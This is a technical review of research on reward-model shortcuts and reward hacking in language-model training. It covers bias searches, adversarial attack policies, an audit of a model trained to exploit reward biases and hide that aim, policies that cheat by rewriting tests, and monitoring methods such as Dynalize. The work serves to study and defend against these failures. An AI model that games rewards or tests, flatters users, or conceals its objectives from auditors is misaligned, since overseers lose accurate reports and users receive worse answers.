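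The table shows the results on AlpacaEval. Win rates are adjusted for length, and a rate above 50% means the corrected reward model chose better responses than the uncorrected one.

| Reward model | Correlation within prompts, uncorrected | With Fein and colleagues' correction | With calibration | Win rate, Fein and colleagues' correction | Win rate, calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.005 | 0.048 | 54.4% | 50.4% |
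| AllenAI Llama 8B | −0.061 | −0.011 | −0.099 | 46.2% | 48.7% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 0.134 | 0.087 | −0.065 | 51.5% | 50.1% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 0.065 | 0.032 | −0.138 | 51.7% | 48.2% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 0.088 | 0.041 | −0.228 | 51.8% | 51.2% |

After calibration, all four newer reward models favored shorter responses to the same prompt. On GSM8K, however, calibration left all five models favoring longer ones. This could happen if harder problems led to longer and worse solutions. Calibration lowered the AllenAI model's accuracy on GSM8K from 71.5% to 67.9% and changed the other four models' accuracy by at most 0.6 points.

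Fein and colleagues' correction reduced the correlation between reward and length among responses to the same AlpacaEval prompt for every reward model, and improved the choices of four of them. With the AllenAI model, the correlation shrank almost to zero, but the win rate was only 46.2%. Reducing a reward model's reliance on length does not guarantee better responses, even when researchers measure that reliance among responses to the same prompt.

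These effects are mostly small. The win rates with calibration are all within two points of 50%, and the length adjustment is imperfect, so a change in length alone could move them slightly. The researchers also used only one calibration strength, although Huang and colleagues let users adjust it. The re-test did not track confidence or any other feature besides length, so it cannot show whether the failures were substitution or overcorrection.

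### The survey of 30 papers

Lamparth and colleagues then surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning. None reported enough information to certify success under Theorem 3.10. In five of them, true quality fell in at least one setting. For two of the five, by Huang and colleagues and by Fein and colleagues, this evidence comes from the re-test. Twelve others reported better policies but did not track a full list of other features. The remaining 13 did not isolate the correction's effect on the policy's quality.

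One of the five failures occurred when Singhal and colleagues tried balancing the lengths of preferred and rejected answers in their data. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On the synthetic dialogues, balancing hardly reduced the correlation between score and length, and the resulting policy won only 44% of comparisons with an ordinary one. But on the Stack Exchange questions, the policy trained with balancing won 57%.

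Crome is among the 12 works that reported better policies. Srivastava and colleagues measured its effect on length and on refusals of harmless requests, but not on the confidence of the policy's responses. None of the 30 works measured confidence after optimization, so they could not have detected the side effect seen in the GRPO experiment.

This gap in the evidence does not mean that the corrections failed. The standard for success is also strict, because every other listed feature must stay the same. With enough samples, almost any correction will measurably change one of them, so many useful corrections would count as contaminated successes.

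Some corrections control length while quality improves. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary GRPO doubled the average response length of the language model Qwen3-8B on Arena-Hard-Auto, a test of chat quality, from 1,171 tokens to 2,343. With GR³, a method that rescales the rewards, the model's score rose from 77.2 to 92.8 while its average length rose only to 1,178 tokens. During GR³ training, responses grew longer at first, then shorter once quality had stabilized. These figures don't measure changes in confidence or sycophancy, but a gain of more than 15 points makes a serious overall loss of quality unlikely, unless the test's judge shares the reward model's biases.

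Theorem 3.9 proves that a benchmark can hide a failed correction, but not how often this happens. The re-test gives a rough indication for two length corrections. Of the ten combinations of correction and reward model on AlpacaEval, six produced significantly better choices, three produced significantly worse ones, and one made no clear difference.

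## Searching a reward model for shortcuts before training a policy on it

Developers can correct or track a shortcut only after they have named it. Several recent methods search for unnamed shortcuts before policy training begins, usually in three steps. First, a language model proposes features that might matter, such as an apology at the start of a response. Next, the researchers measure how often each feature goes with preferred or high-scoring responses. Finally, they change only that feature and check whether the reward model's score changes.

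The last step is necessary because a model can ignore a pattern in its training data. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) found an example in MultiNLI's sentence pairs. When the first sentence contained "always" or "every" and the second contained "never" or "no", the odds of a contradiction were ten times as high as otherwise. Yet neither of the two classifiers they trained on this data relied on the pattern.

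### Patterns in the RewardBench 2 data

In UNMASK, a language model reads examples without their labels and writes each suspected pattern as a short program that returns true or false for any text. One program might check whether a response has more than five list items. The researchers run every program on the data, keep those that predict a label significantly better than chance, and retest them on held-out examples. To test a classifier, they have another language model edit the text until the program returns false, without changing the correct label, and measure how far the classifier's prediction shifts.

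Ravuru and Srivastava ran the search on each of the six parts of RewardBench 2 without specifying what to look for. In Focus, the patterns that best identified rejected answers mostly concerned length and formatting. Headers predicted the label in Factuality, as did teacher-like openings in Math. The strongest pattern was in Safety, where apologetic refusals had an odds ratio of 161 and every response that contained one had the same label.

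They describe these patterns as known reward-model biases, but this run found them in the benchmark's labels. It stopped after the second step and did not test a reward model. If headers predict the right answer in Factuality, a reward model could score well there by rewarding headers, but the run gives no evidence that any reward model does so.

Some of the patterns may not be shortcuts. Refusing is often the correct response to a harmful request, and refusals tend to include apologies. Similarly, in each of two sentiment datasets, UNMASK found ten words or phrases that strongly predicted whether a review was positive. When the researchers edited out the 13 that were common enough to test, the classifier's predictions hardly changed. They explain that such words express the sentiment the label measures. Only an intervention on a reward model could show whether it rewards the apology or the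 refusal.

None of the 95 candidates survived in the Precise_IF part. Ravuru and Srivastava point out that they cannot tell with their method whether this part has no surface shortcuts or has some that the programs cannot express. A program can easily count list items or match words but, they concede, cannot capture biases of topic or style.

### Changing one feature and rescoring the response

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, carried out all three steps on the Skywork reward model from the length-penalty experiment. For a feature A, they define the strength of the bias as the average of

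r(x, y with A) − r(x, y without A),

where the two responses differ as little as possible apart from A. They count A as a bias if this average is positive and a second AI model, acting as judge, prefers the version without A more than half the time.

The search starts by showing a language model some responses and their scores and asking what the high-scoring ones have in common. Another language model adds each proposed feature to some responses and removes it from others. The search keeps the features that the reward model rates highest and the judge rates lowest, generates variations on them, and repeats the process. It covered 20 kinds of prompt and found 17 candidate features, all from seven of those kinds. On new prompts, ten of the 17 had statistically significant effects on both the reward model's and the judge's ratings.

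The most surprising bias was a preference for triple spaces between words. One sampled response contained a typo, so the language model proposed spelling errors as a feature. The reward model gave those lower scores, but variations on that feature led to doubled words, then extra spacing, then triple spaces, which raised the score by 0.41 points. The judge preferred the triple-spaced version in only 3% of pairs.

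A shortcut like this may never affect a policy, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the starting model writes triple spaces in one response in a billion. With β at 0.1, a bonus of 0.41 points multiplies the odds by about 60, so the best policy would use them in only about one response in 17 million. More worryingly, they also found that when users asked about events that never happened, the reward model gave about 2.5 points more to responses with invented details. Language models already invent details, so a policy could easily learn to do it more.

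In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a language model to explain why a reward model scored one response above another. They test each explanation by adding the feature it describes to the lower-scoring response and removing that feature from the higher-scoring one. An explanation passes if the first edit raises the score and the second lowers it. They then train the explainer on which of its explanations passed.

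On new pairs, 38% to 48% of its explanations passed both tests, depending on the reward model and the explainer, compared with 35% to 38% for GPT-4o and 19% to 23% for a method that chooses from a fixed list of features. If every edit were equally likely to raise or lower the score, a wrong explanation would pass both tests a quarter of the time. A single pass is therefore weak evidence for a feature, and passes on many pairs are much stronger evidence.

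From 50 response pairs scored by a reward model called RM-Mistral-7B, the researchers kept the explanations that survived this filter and grouped them into six suspected shortcuts:

- padding that repeats the same content
- formal or technical wording that makes ordinary content seem expert
- restating the user's own details
- adding related topics that the user did not ask about
- more decisive wording than the content supports
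- precise ranges of uncertainty that make an answer seem well calibrated.

They then added suspected shortcuts to rejected answers, left the preferred answers unchanged, and retrained three reward models on the resulting pairs. As a control, they retrained each model on the same number of ordinary preference pairs. The table shows percent accuracy on two tests of resistance to superficial features.

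| Reward model | RewardHackBench: original | Ordinary pairs | Targeted pairs | JudgeBiasBench: original | Ordinary pairs | Targeted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX Llama 3 | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 | 62.6 | 65.1 | 70.4 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 | 69.0 | 70.1 | 74.5 |
| Skywork Qwen 1.7B | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 | 75.8 | 76.4 | 76.6 |

Ordinary pairs also produced more than half of the improvement on RewardHackBench. On JudgeBiasBench, most of the gain for the first two models came from targeting the shortcuts, but the Skywork model barely benefited. Accuracy on JudgeBench, a general test, changed by less than two points for every model.

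This is good evidence that a search can find features worth correcting. But the retraining adds each feature only to losing answers, so a reward model could learn to penalize the feature even where it is useful. That would be a particular problem for ranges of uncertainty, which an honest answer often has to include. Optimization may also shift to another feature, as it did after the length penalty.

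### Biases that a linear correction can and cannot remove

A search can also start from biases that researchers have already seen in language models. Fein and colleagues searched five reward models this way, four of them at or near the top of the field. Besides the problems with length and expressions of doubt described earlier, they found sycophancy and two biases that nobody had documented in reward models.

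The sycophancy test added a user's suggestion only to questions that the reward model answered correctly without one. When the suggestion was wrong, the five models sided with the user in 24% to 63% of cases. One of the new biases was a preference for some positions in a list of answer options. All five models showed it, with differences of 2% to 28% between positions.

The other new bias concerns the style of particular language models. The researchers measured how probable each response was under one language model, then subtracted the median for nine others. A high value means the response reads like that model's own writing. The correlation between this measure and the reward averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but it reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models. Some of this correlation may reflect quality, since some models write better answers. Nobody had to describe the style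 in words, so the measure can detect a bias that UNMASK's programs would miss. However, the developer can't learn from it which phrases or habits to remove.

Their correction works on h, the list of numbers with which the reward model represents a response just before scoring it. To find the direction for doubt, for example, they average h over answers that begin "I'm not entirely sure" and over the same answers without that phrase. The difference between the averages, scaled to length 1, is a direction p. They then replace h with

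h − α(p · h)p,

where α is usually 1. If the score is a weighted sum w · h, this subtracts α(p · h)(w · p) from it. The correction therefore charges the same price for each unit of the feature in every response.

A fixed correction worked fairly well for length and expressions of doubt, and clearly reduced position bias in three of the five models. With all three corrections together, average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. But the strength of the correction still matters. A related test measured whether reward models favored statements of high confidence when the answer was right. Full correction raised the correlation between favored confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 for one Skywork model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for another, apparently because the corrected direction also carried useful information.

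This correction did not work for sycophancy. Agreement with a correct user and agreement with a mistaken one lie along much the same direction, so making the reward model less likely to endorse wrong suggestions also made it less likely to endorse right ones. Fein and colleagues also class sensitivity to model style as resistant to correction, because it is mixed with content and varies with the prompt. A developer can therefore find and name a shortcut and still have no simple way to remove it.

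### Training a policy to find high-scoring bad answers

Searches that start from ordinary responses can easily miss rare flaws, such as the odd phrase in the earlier example that occurs in one response in ten thousand. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, instead train a policy to look for such flaws. Their method, Adv-RM, rewards the policy with

r₁(x, y) − λ · r₂(x, y),

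where r₁ is the reward model under attack, r₂ is a second reward model, and λ is between 8 and 12. The policy receives this reward only if r₁ scores its response above the average for ordinary responses. It therefore learns to write answers that the first model likes and the second strongly dislikes.

An attack succeeded if the reward model scored the policy's answer above an ordinary one that human judges preferred. This happened in 100% of cases for a Skywork model with 27 billion parameters, 83% for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron 70B and 79% for its Nemotron 340B. Simply optimizing a policy against each reward model for too long succeeded in only 18% to 24% of cases. The Skywork model gave high scores to answers that repeated the prompt, Llama-Nemotron to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and Nemotron 340B to answers without punctuation.

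The success rate against Llama-Nemotron fell from 83% with human judges to 24% when Llama 405B replaced them. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that the attacks may fool AI judges too. This is a concern for any search that uses an AI judge to decide what counts as a flaw, including the one that found triple spacing.

They also acknowledge that Adv-RM may miss a bad answer if both reward models score it highly. The formula makes this likely. Suppose a bad but flattering answer earns 1 point from each model, and an answer containing gibberish earns 1 point from the first and −2 from the second. With λ at 10, the policy receives −9 for flattery and 21 for gibberish, so training steers it away from flattery, the shortcut that both models share. If most annotators enjoy flattery, most reward models will probably share that shortcut.

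The researchers retrained the reward model with about 1,000 added pairs in which the attack was the rejected answer. Policies trained against the new reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as with ordinary training. Adding more attacks made the results worse, and the researchers suspect this was because the attacks were too similar to one another. After two rounds of attack and retraining, which took about three times as much compute as ordinary training, Adv-RM no longer found successful attacks. This is encouraging, but the attack policy only succeeds when the two reward models disagree, so it could also have failed because the only flaws left were ones both models share.

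### An audit of a model trained to exploit reward-model biases

In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether people could find shortcuts without knowing what they were. They trained a language model to exploit a long list of invented reward-model biases and hide that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model, and three found the hidden objective. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) notes that even tens of researcher-hours were not enough for every team to succeed.

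In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model using Llama 3.3 70B. They first trained it on invented documents describing 52 biases, such as recommending films, adding needless decimal places and giving a country's population in brackets. They then trained it to act on most of these biases. It also began to exploit five they had left out of this stage, which suggests it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models.

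The replication gives some evidence about what access an auditor needs. After further training to resist questioning, the model almost never revealed its aim in conversation, even when the questioner already knew it. Two less direct techniques also failed: asking the model to write the user's next message, and asking it to complete a passage about an assistant behaving strangely. In the original audit, these techniques had revealed information about the biases in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples, respectively.

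The researchers got more promising results by looking inside the model with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's internal activity into simpler features. One feature was active both when the model applied a bias and when it read the documents describing the biases. The researchers are unsure whether this feature would have led a team to the hidden goal. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an AI agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools found the hidden goal in 42% of attempts.

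These audits examined a policy. A reward model is easier to search in one respect, because it scores any text it is given. A developer can test a suspected shortcut directly, without relying on a policy whose answers may conceal it, though it is harder to think of the right text to try.

### Measuring recall with planted shortcuts

A search that finds nothing is informative only if it would probably have found any shortcut that existed. A search's recall is the share of existing shortcuts that it finds. Nobody has a complete list of a real reward model's shortcuts, but a developer can plant some and count how many the search finds. The developer can plant a shortcut by adding a fixed bonus to the score whenever a response has a chosen feature, or by training the reward model on altered preference pairs, much as Hahm and colleagues planted a preference for the word "AI".

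Wang and colleagues used the first method with three features: openings such as "Sure", section headers, and lists. The language model often proposed the right feature even when they added so much random noise that the bonus was hard to detect. The model did best when the feature appeared in some sampled responses but was missing from many others. They conclude that their search probably hasn't missed any obvious and pervasive biases. That is reasonable for familiar formatting habits like these three, but the test included no other kind of feature and covered only the proposal step. The later filters, which the researchers made strict to avoid false alarms, could still discard a real shortcut.

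Recall also depends on which prompts the search covers. On a broad mix of prompts, the Skywork model favored only one of seven formatting features, bold text. On requests for how-to guides, it also strongly favored lists, which a search using only the broad mix would have missed.

The way researchers plant a behavior can matter as much as the search. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors. An AI investigator that could only chat with the models identified the behavior in 35.5% of attempts, and adding the best tool raised this to 58.0%. With that tool, success exceeded 80% for models that had learned the behavior from documents describing it. The tool helped only modestly for models that had learned from example conversations, and hardly at all for those with the strongest training against confession. A developer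 who planted shortcuts only through documents could greatly overestimate the search's recall.

Kocher and colleagues report lower recall for a search that uses less compute. Their method compares the probabilities a language model gives each possible next token before and after fine-tuning, then lists the tokens whose probability rose most. On a model with planted biases, one pass over general text found tokens related to about a third of the biases. The method doesn't require guessing what to look for, but it examines a language model's predictions, so it would need changes to work on a reward model's scores.

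Suppose a developer plants 20 shortcuts and a search finds 15 of them, along with nine that nobody planted. If the unplanted shortcuts are as likely to be found as the planted ones, the search has found about 75% of them, so there are about 12 in total and three remain. If they are only half as likely to be found, there are about 24 and 15 remain. The planted results don't show how much harder the unplanted shortcuts are to find. Even if the search found all 20 planted shortcuts, its true recall could be as low as 86%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

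Rediscovering known biases has the same weakness. Researchers probably noticed length, formatting and sycophancy first because these biases are common and easy to describe, which also makes them easy for a search to find. The language models that propose candidates may also have been trained on papers about them. Wang et al. tried to limit this by not telling their model that the task was to find flaws in a reward model. It is not surprising that the six shortcuts from He et al. look familiar, because their explainer was trained partly on two datasets chosen to cover known kinds of reward hacking.

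UNMASK's results on CivilComments are somewhat better evidence. Its patterns recovered six of the eight demographic identities that the dataset's creators had labeled, without access to those labels, while a search based on single-word statistics recovered none. But UNMASK missed "male" and "female", two of the most ordinary words on the list. A stronger test would have one team plant shortcuts and another search for them. The planted shortcuts would include some that are rare, some that matter only for certain prompts, and some that have no short description.

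## Catching shortcuts while the policy is being trained

Policy training is a search for shortcuts, because every update moves the policy toward whatever the reward model scores highly. Baldo and colleagues take advantage of this in Dynalize, a method that examines the policy's responses during training and penalizes behaviors the reward model seems to overvalue, so the developer doesn't have to list any shortcuts before training starts.

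### How Dynalize adds and drops penalties

At each training step, the policy writes 16 responses to each of 32 prompts. Training reinforces responses that score above the average for their prompt. Every five steps, a large language model called the proposer reads 32 recent responses, two from each of 16 prompts. It also receives their reward-model scores, labels marking the ones that training would reinforce, and the current list of penalties. If it finds the same flaw in high-scoring responses to at least two prompts, it may write one new penalty. A further check rejects penalties that repeat an existing one.

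A smaller language model, the judge, then checks every response against all active penalties. The reward at step t is

r_t(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ · Σ_j h_j(x, y),

where r is the reward model's score and the sum covers the active penalties. h_j is 1 if the judge finds behavior j in the response and 0 otherwise, and λ was 0.5. Dynalize drops a penalty when none of the sampled responses triggers it, though the proposer can write it again later.

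Suppose a reward model gives an extra 0.3 points to replies that open with "Okay". The 0.5-point penalty turns this advantage into a disadvantage of 0.2 points, so training starts to favor other openings. But if all 16 replies to a prompt open with "Okay", they all lose the same 0.5 points and the penalty has no effect. Dynalize therefore has to detect a behavior before every reply shows it. The penalty would also be too small to offset a behavior that earns more than 0.5 extra points.

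### Results in counseling and creative writing

In the counseling task, the policy wrote the next reply in a conversation with a patient, and the reward model had learned from clinical psychologists' preferences. In the writing task, the policy wrote short stories, and the reward model had learned from people's preferences between stories. Baldo and colleagues trained the policy for 200 steps and measured quality with two outside benchmarks, MindEval (scored from 1 to 6) and EQ-Bench Creative Writing (0 to 100).

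| Training reward | Counseling, best checkpoint | Counseling, final | Writing, best checkpoint | Writing, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

Late in training, the policies trained on the reward model alone scored higher on the reward model than the Dynalize policies in both tasks, even though their benchmark scores were lower and had been falling. Stopping at the best checkpoint would have closed nearly three-quarters of the final gap with Dynalize, but a developer would need an outside measure of quality to find that checkpoint.

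GLM 5.2 was both the proposer and the benchmark judge, which could have favored Dynalize. The researchers rescored the counseling conversations with two other language models, and Dynalize's lead late in training was at least as large (0.46 and 0.64 points, compared with 0.45 under GLM 5.2). About half of that lead came from one of MindEval's five criteria, which rates whether replies are natural and free of repeated phrases. Many of the penalties target similar flaws, so clinical quality improved less than the overall score suggests.

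Without penalties, a few habits became widespread. The "Okay" openings mentioned earlier reached about 60% of counseling replies, and almost all stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. With Dynalize, the "Okay" openings spread in the same way until a penalty explicitly covered them. Habits also spread to the policy's private reasoning, which the reward model never scored. The share of reasoning traces that named the online forum where the prompts came from rose from 1% to 59%.

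One reply that begins with "Okay" is harmless, but a reward model that reads one reply at a time cannot detect that most other replies begin the same way. In a further experiment, the policy wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient, and the reward model could read the earlier ones. Quality still declined while the reward rose.

The discoveries were partly prompted. The proposer's instructions listed length inflation, stacked questions, formulaic openings and closings, and templated structure as typical patterns, and several of the 20 counseling penalties match them. The writing penalties are better evidence that the method can find unnamed shortcuts. Some targeted villains who abandon their beliefs after one short speech, and others targeted twists revealing that a character's harmful act had secretly saved lives.

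### Retraining the reward model on what Dynalize found

Once Dynalize has identified these behaviors, a developer could try to remove them from the reward model itself. Baldo and colleagues tested this in the counseling task. For each new pair, they chose a preferred response that triggered no penalty and scored above the 75th percentile under the original reward model. The rejected response answered the same prompt but triggered at least one penalty. They added about 15,000 of these pairs to the roughly 30,000 original ones and trained a new reward model.

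The new reward model's accuracy on the test set was 78.61%, compared with 78.48% for the original. When the researchers trained a policy against the new model, MindEval scores again rose and then fell while the reward kept rising. Dynalize found 15 behaviors in a run with the new model, and the researchers describe these as mostly different from the first 20.

That description is too favorable, because at least six of the 15 closely match earlier ones, including restating the patient's words before a question, offering a menu of answers and explaining the clinical rationale at length. The title "Stacked multi-part questions" appears in both lists. Retraining apparently failed to remove some of the shortcuts it targeted and allowed others to emerge.

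Some behaviors do seem new, such as ending a conversation with a single word like "Night." Many of the original penalties targeted padding, so the new pairs may have taught the reward model to overvalue brevity. That would resemble the substitution that followed the length penalty, but the experiment did not test this explanation.

The way the researchers chose the preferred responses may also have preserved unlisted shortcuts. Suppose half of all responses have a feature that earns them one undeserved point from the original reward model, and scores otherwise vary with a standard deviation of one point. About 79% of the top-scoring quarter would then have the feature. If the feature were unrelated to the penalties, half of the rejected responses would have it. Training on these pairs would lead the next reward model to favor the feature too. New judgments from psychologists could have corrected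 this, but the researchers built the pairs automatically.

Test accuracy barely changed, so it could not be used to predict that hacking would return. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) even found that accuracy on RewardBench 2 was negatively correlated with how much policies improved, while accuracy on the prompts used in policy training predicted that improvement better.

This experiment is good evidence that one round of automatic correction can fail, but it covers only one task and one private reward model. Other researchers have had more success with retraining. Bukharin and colleagues extended useful training by adding adversarial examples, as described earlier. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026), an AI judge preferred policies trained against adversarially trained reward models to those trained against ordinary ones.

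Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, collected new labels on the latest policy's responses in each of four rounds, using a larger reward model in place of human annotators. Overoptimization decreased over the rounds, especially when they kept all the earlier data, but a small amount remained after the fourth. Their language models were very small, with at most 410 million parameters, but the result still suggests that repeated retraining with new labels works better than a single automatic correction.

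### Training a policy to expose the reward model

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) search for exploits before they train the final policy. They train a policy called the Hacker against a fixed reward model. A classifier called the Auditor reads the reward model's internal features and learns to distinguish the Hacker's exploits from good responses, while the Hacker learns to evade it. When they train the final policy, they multiply each reward by a power of the Auditor's estimated probability that the response is genuine.

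They also retrained the reward model on the Hacker's responses. The table shows their results for Llama-3.1-8B, where "code gaming" means passing visible tests by cheating.

| Measure | Before reinforcement learning | Ordinary training | Retrained reward model | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy rate (%) | 34.1 | 67.6 | 43.1 | 36.4 |
| Response length (tokens) | 142 | 341 | 184 | 157 |
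| Code gaming rate (%) | 3.8 | 56.9 | 32.3 | 18.4 |

Retraining removed about three-quarters of the increase in sycophancy and length but less than half of the increase in code gaming. The Auditor did better on all three.

In the test most relevant to unnamed shortcuts, Beigi and colleagues used an Auditor on an exploit it had not been trained to detect. An Auditor trained only on sycophancy cut average response length from 347 tokens to 178, and one trained only on length bias cut the sycophancy rate from 72.4% to 42.1%. Transfer to code gaming was much weaker. A detector can therefore suppress some exploits it was not trained on, at least when they resemble ones it has learned. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that the Auditor may miss failures caused by flaws in the preference data, which could include a shared preference for flattery among annotators.

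### When hacking begins

Before the main training run, a developer could also optimize a trial policy against the reward model, examine its responses and then discard the policy. This follows the advice of Lamparth and colleagues, whose theorem supports measuring optimized policies over testing a reward model on fixed responses. But a trial can only reveal the shortcuts that the policy finds before the trial ends.

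Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how long this can take. They used a language model to score responses against written criteria, then added 0.5 points whenever a response had a planted feature. They tested four features on two datasets, one of health questions and one of instruction-following tasks. They counted hacking as having begun once two measures had passed set thresholds: the gap between the biased and original scores, and the feature's frequency among high-scoring responses.

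They also used odds ratios to measure how strongly each feature was associated with success at the real task during the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in successful responses than in unsuccessful ones.

| Dataset | Planted preference | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Warm closing phrases | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
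| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | A particular format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Instructions | Warm closing phrases | not reported | not within the run |
| Health | A particular format | not reported | not within the run |

A 100-step trial would have reached the onset of hacking in two of the eight cases, and a 400-step trial in four. Features that were more common in successful responses tended to take over early, presumably because training reinforced them along with good answers. Self-praise was more common in unsuccessful responses and took over hundreds of steps later. A short trial could therefore miss the shortcuts that conflict most with real quality.

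The odds ratio is not a reliable way to decide how long a trial should be. When the researchers changed the bonus to 0.3 or 1 point, the format preference on instructions had a higher odds ratio than the word preference on health questions but took over much later. The onset of the format preference is also less certain, since other reasonable thresholds put it as late as step 443. The researchers suggest that hacking never began in the last two cases because those features were rare in the responses.

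The onset also depends on the size of the bonus. Raising the bonus from 0.3 points to 1 moved the onset for the word preference on health questions from step 133 to step 70. A small undeserved bonus can therefore stay hidden for longer than a large one, though it may eventually spread just as widely.

The spread was similar in Baldo and colleagues' counseling run, where the proposer wrote 11 of its 20 penalties in the first 100 steps and the last at step 187. The proposer could add only one penalty every five steps, so these figures somewhat overstate the delay.

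Onset also varies between runs with the same training setup. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied policies that could cheat on programming problems. They defined onset as the first step at which at least half the responses cheat. For a given setup, the median onset of five runs differed by an average of 23.5% from the median of five other runs. A policy that cheated more at the start did not necessarily reach onset sooner.

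A simulator fitted to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters predicted the median onset of cheating in a four-billion-parameter model with an error of 11.3%. This suggests that small trials can help predict what happens in larger runs. But the simulator needs a label for every response that counts as cheating, so it cannot predict the onset of a shortcut that nobody has recognized. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) describes an early-warning measure that forecasts sustained hacking roughly 20 to 60 steps ahead, but this measure also relies on known hacks.

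A trial that ends after hacking attempts disappear can be misleading, because the attempts may return. In the coding experiments of *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), policies first tried to rewrite the tests and failed, then went back to solving the problems properly, and later tried rewriting the tests again and succeeded.

### Designing a trial before release

A trial is most informative if it applies more optimization than the final run will. A developer could train for longer, weaken the KL penalty or sample more responses per prompt. Deng and colleagues found that sampling more responses tended to make hacking start earlier, probably because the policy was more likely to discover a rare exploit. Repeating the trial with several random seeds would also help, since a single run may happen to find a shortcut late.

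A long trial can cost as much as the final run, which is one reason to monitor the final run instead and stop it or return to an earlier checkpoint when a problem appears. A smaller policy would make a trial cheaper, but it might not be able to produce some exploits. In Wang, Hao and colleagues' tests, a policy with four billion parameters followed the planted format only 66% of the time when asked to, while it followed the other planted features at least 95% of the time. The format also spread more slowly than the other features after hacking began.

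Whoever monitors a training run should compare responses from different stages. Wang, Hao and colleagues gave an AI agent the prompts, responses and scores from six hacked runs without naming the planted features. Its estimates of when hacking began were off by an average of 20 steps. Simpler monitors that judged each stage separately missed the hacking in three of the six runs. Every run contained hacking, so the test didn't measure how often the agent raises false alarms.

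A recent case at OpenAI shows that a shortcut can get past these stages. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The company later compared training responses that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same tasks that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets it examined, a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality tended to be higher for the responses with those words.

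The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. During training, goblin mentions grew at nearly the same relative rate in responses without that personality, even though the reward applied only to responses with it. A check should therefore include prompts outside the task being rewarded. GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI found the cause, and it had the same habit. Tracking word frequencies during training could have revealed the pattern earlier, but someone would still have had to decide it was a problem.

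### Behaviors that monitoring can miss

Dynalize cannot prevent a shortcut from appearing, because it examines only what the policy already writes. It also samples few responses. A behavior that occurs in 10% of responses to every prompt has an 84% chance of appearing under at least two of the 16 sampled prompts. For a behavior that occurs in 1% of responses, the chance is about 4%. A shortcut that matters only for an unusual kind of prompt could go unnoticed for longer, and Baldo and colleagues tested each policy on only one kind of task.

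Some hacking is also hard to recognize in the text. In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) calculate how a model's weights would have to change to make each response more likely, then sort the responses into two clusters by these changes. An inspector reads 16 examples from each cluster and decides which cluster contains hacking. On mathematics problems with the answer hidden in the prompt, this method detected hacking earlier than methods that monitor the written reasoning. But the inspector still has to recognize hacking in the examples.

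Dynalize's proposer and judge may miss the same flaws as the reward model. If all three are biased toward warm agreement with the user, the policy can become more sycophantic without triggering a penalty. A language model might also penalize something that psychologists value for good reason, such as reflecting a patient's words back before asking a question. The reward formula doesn't distinguish justified penalties from mistaken ones, so the developer needs an outside measure of quality to tell whether the penalties are helping. In the counseling experiment, that measure also came from language models. The three judges agreed that Dynalize was better, but their agreement would not reveal a preference that all three share.
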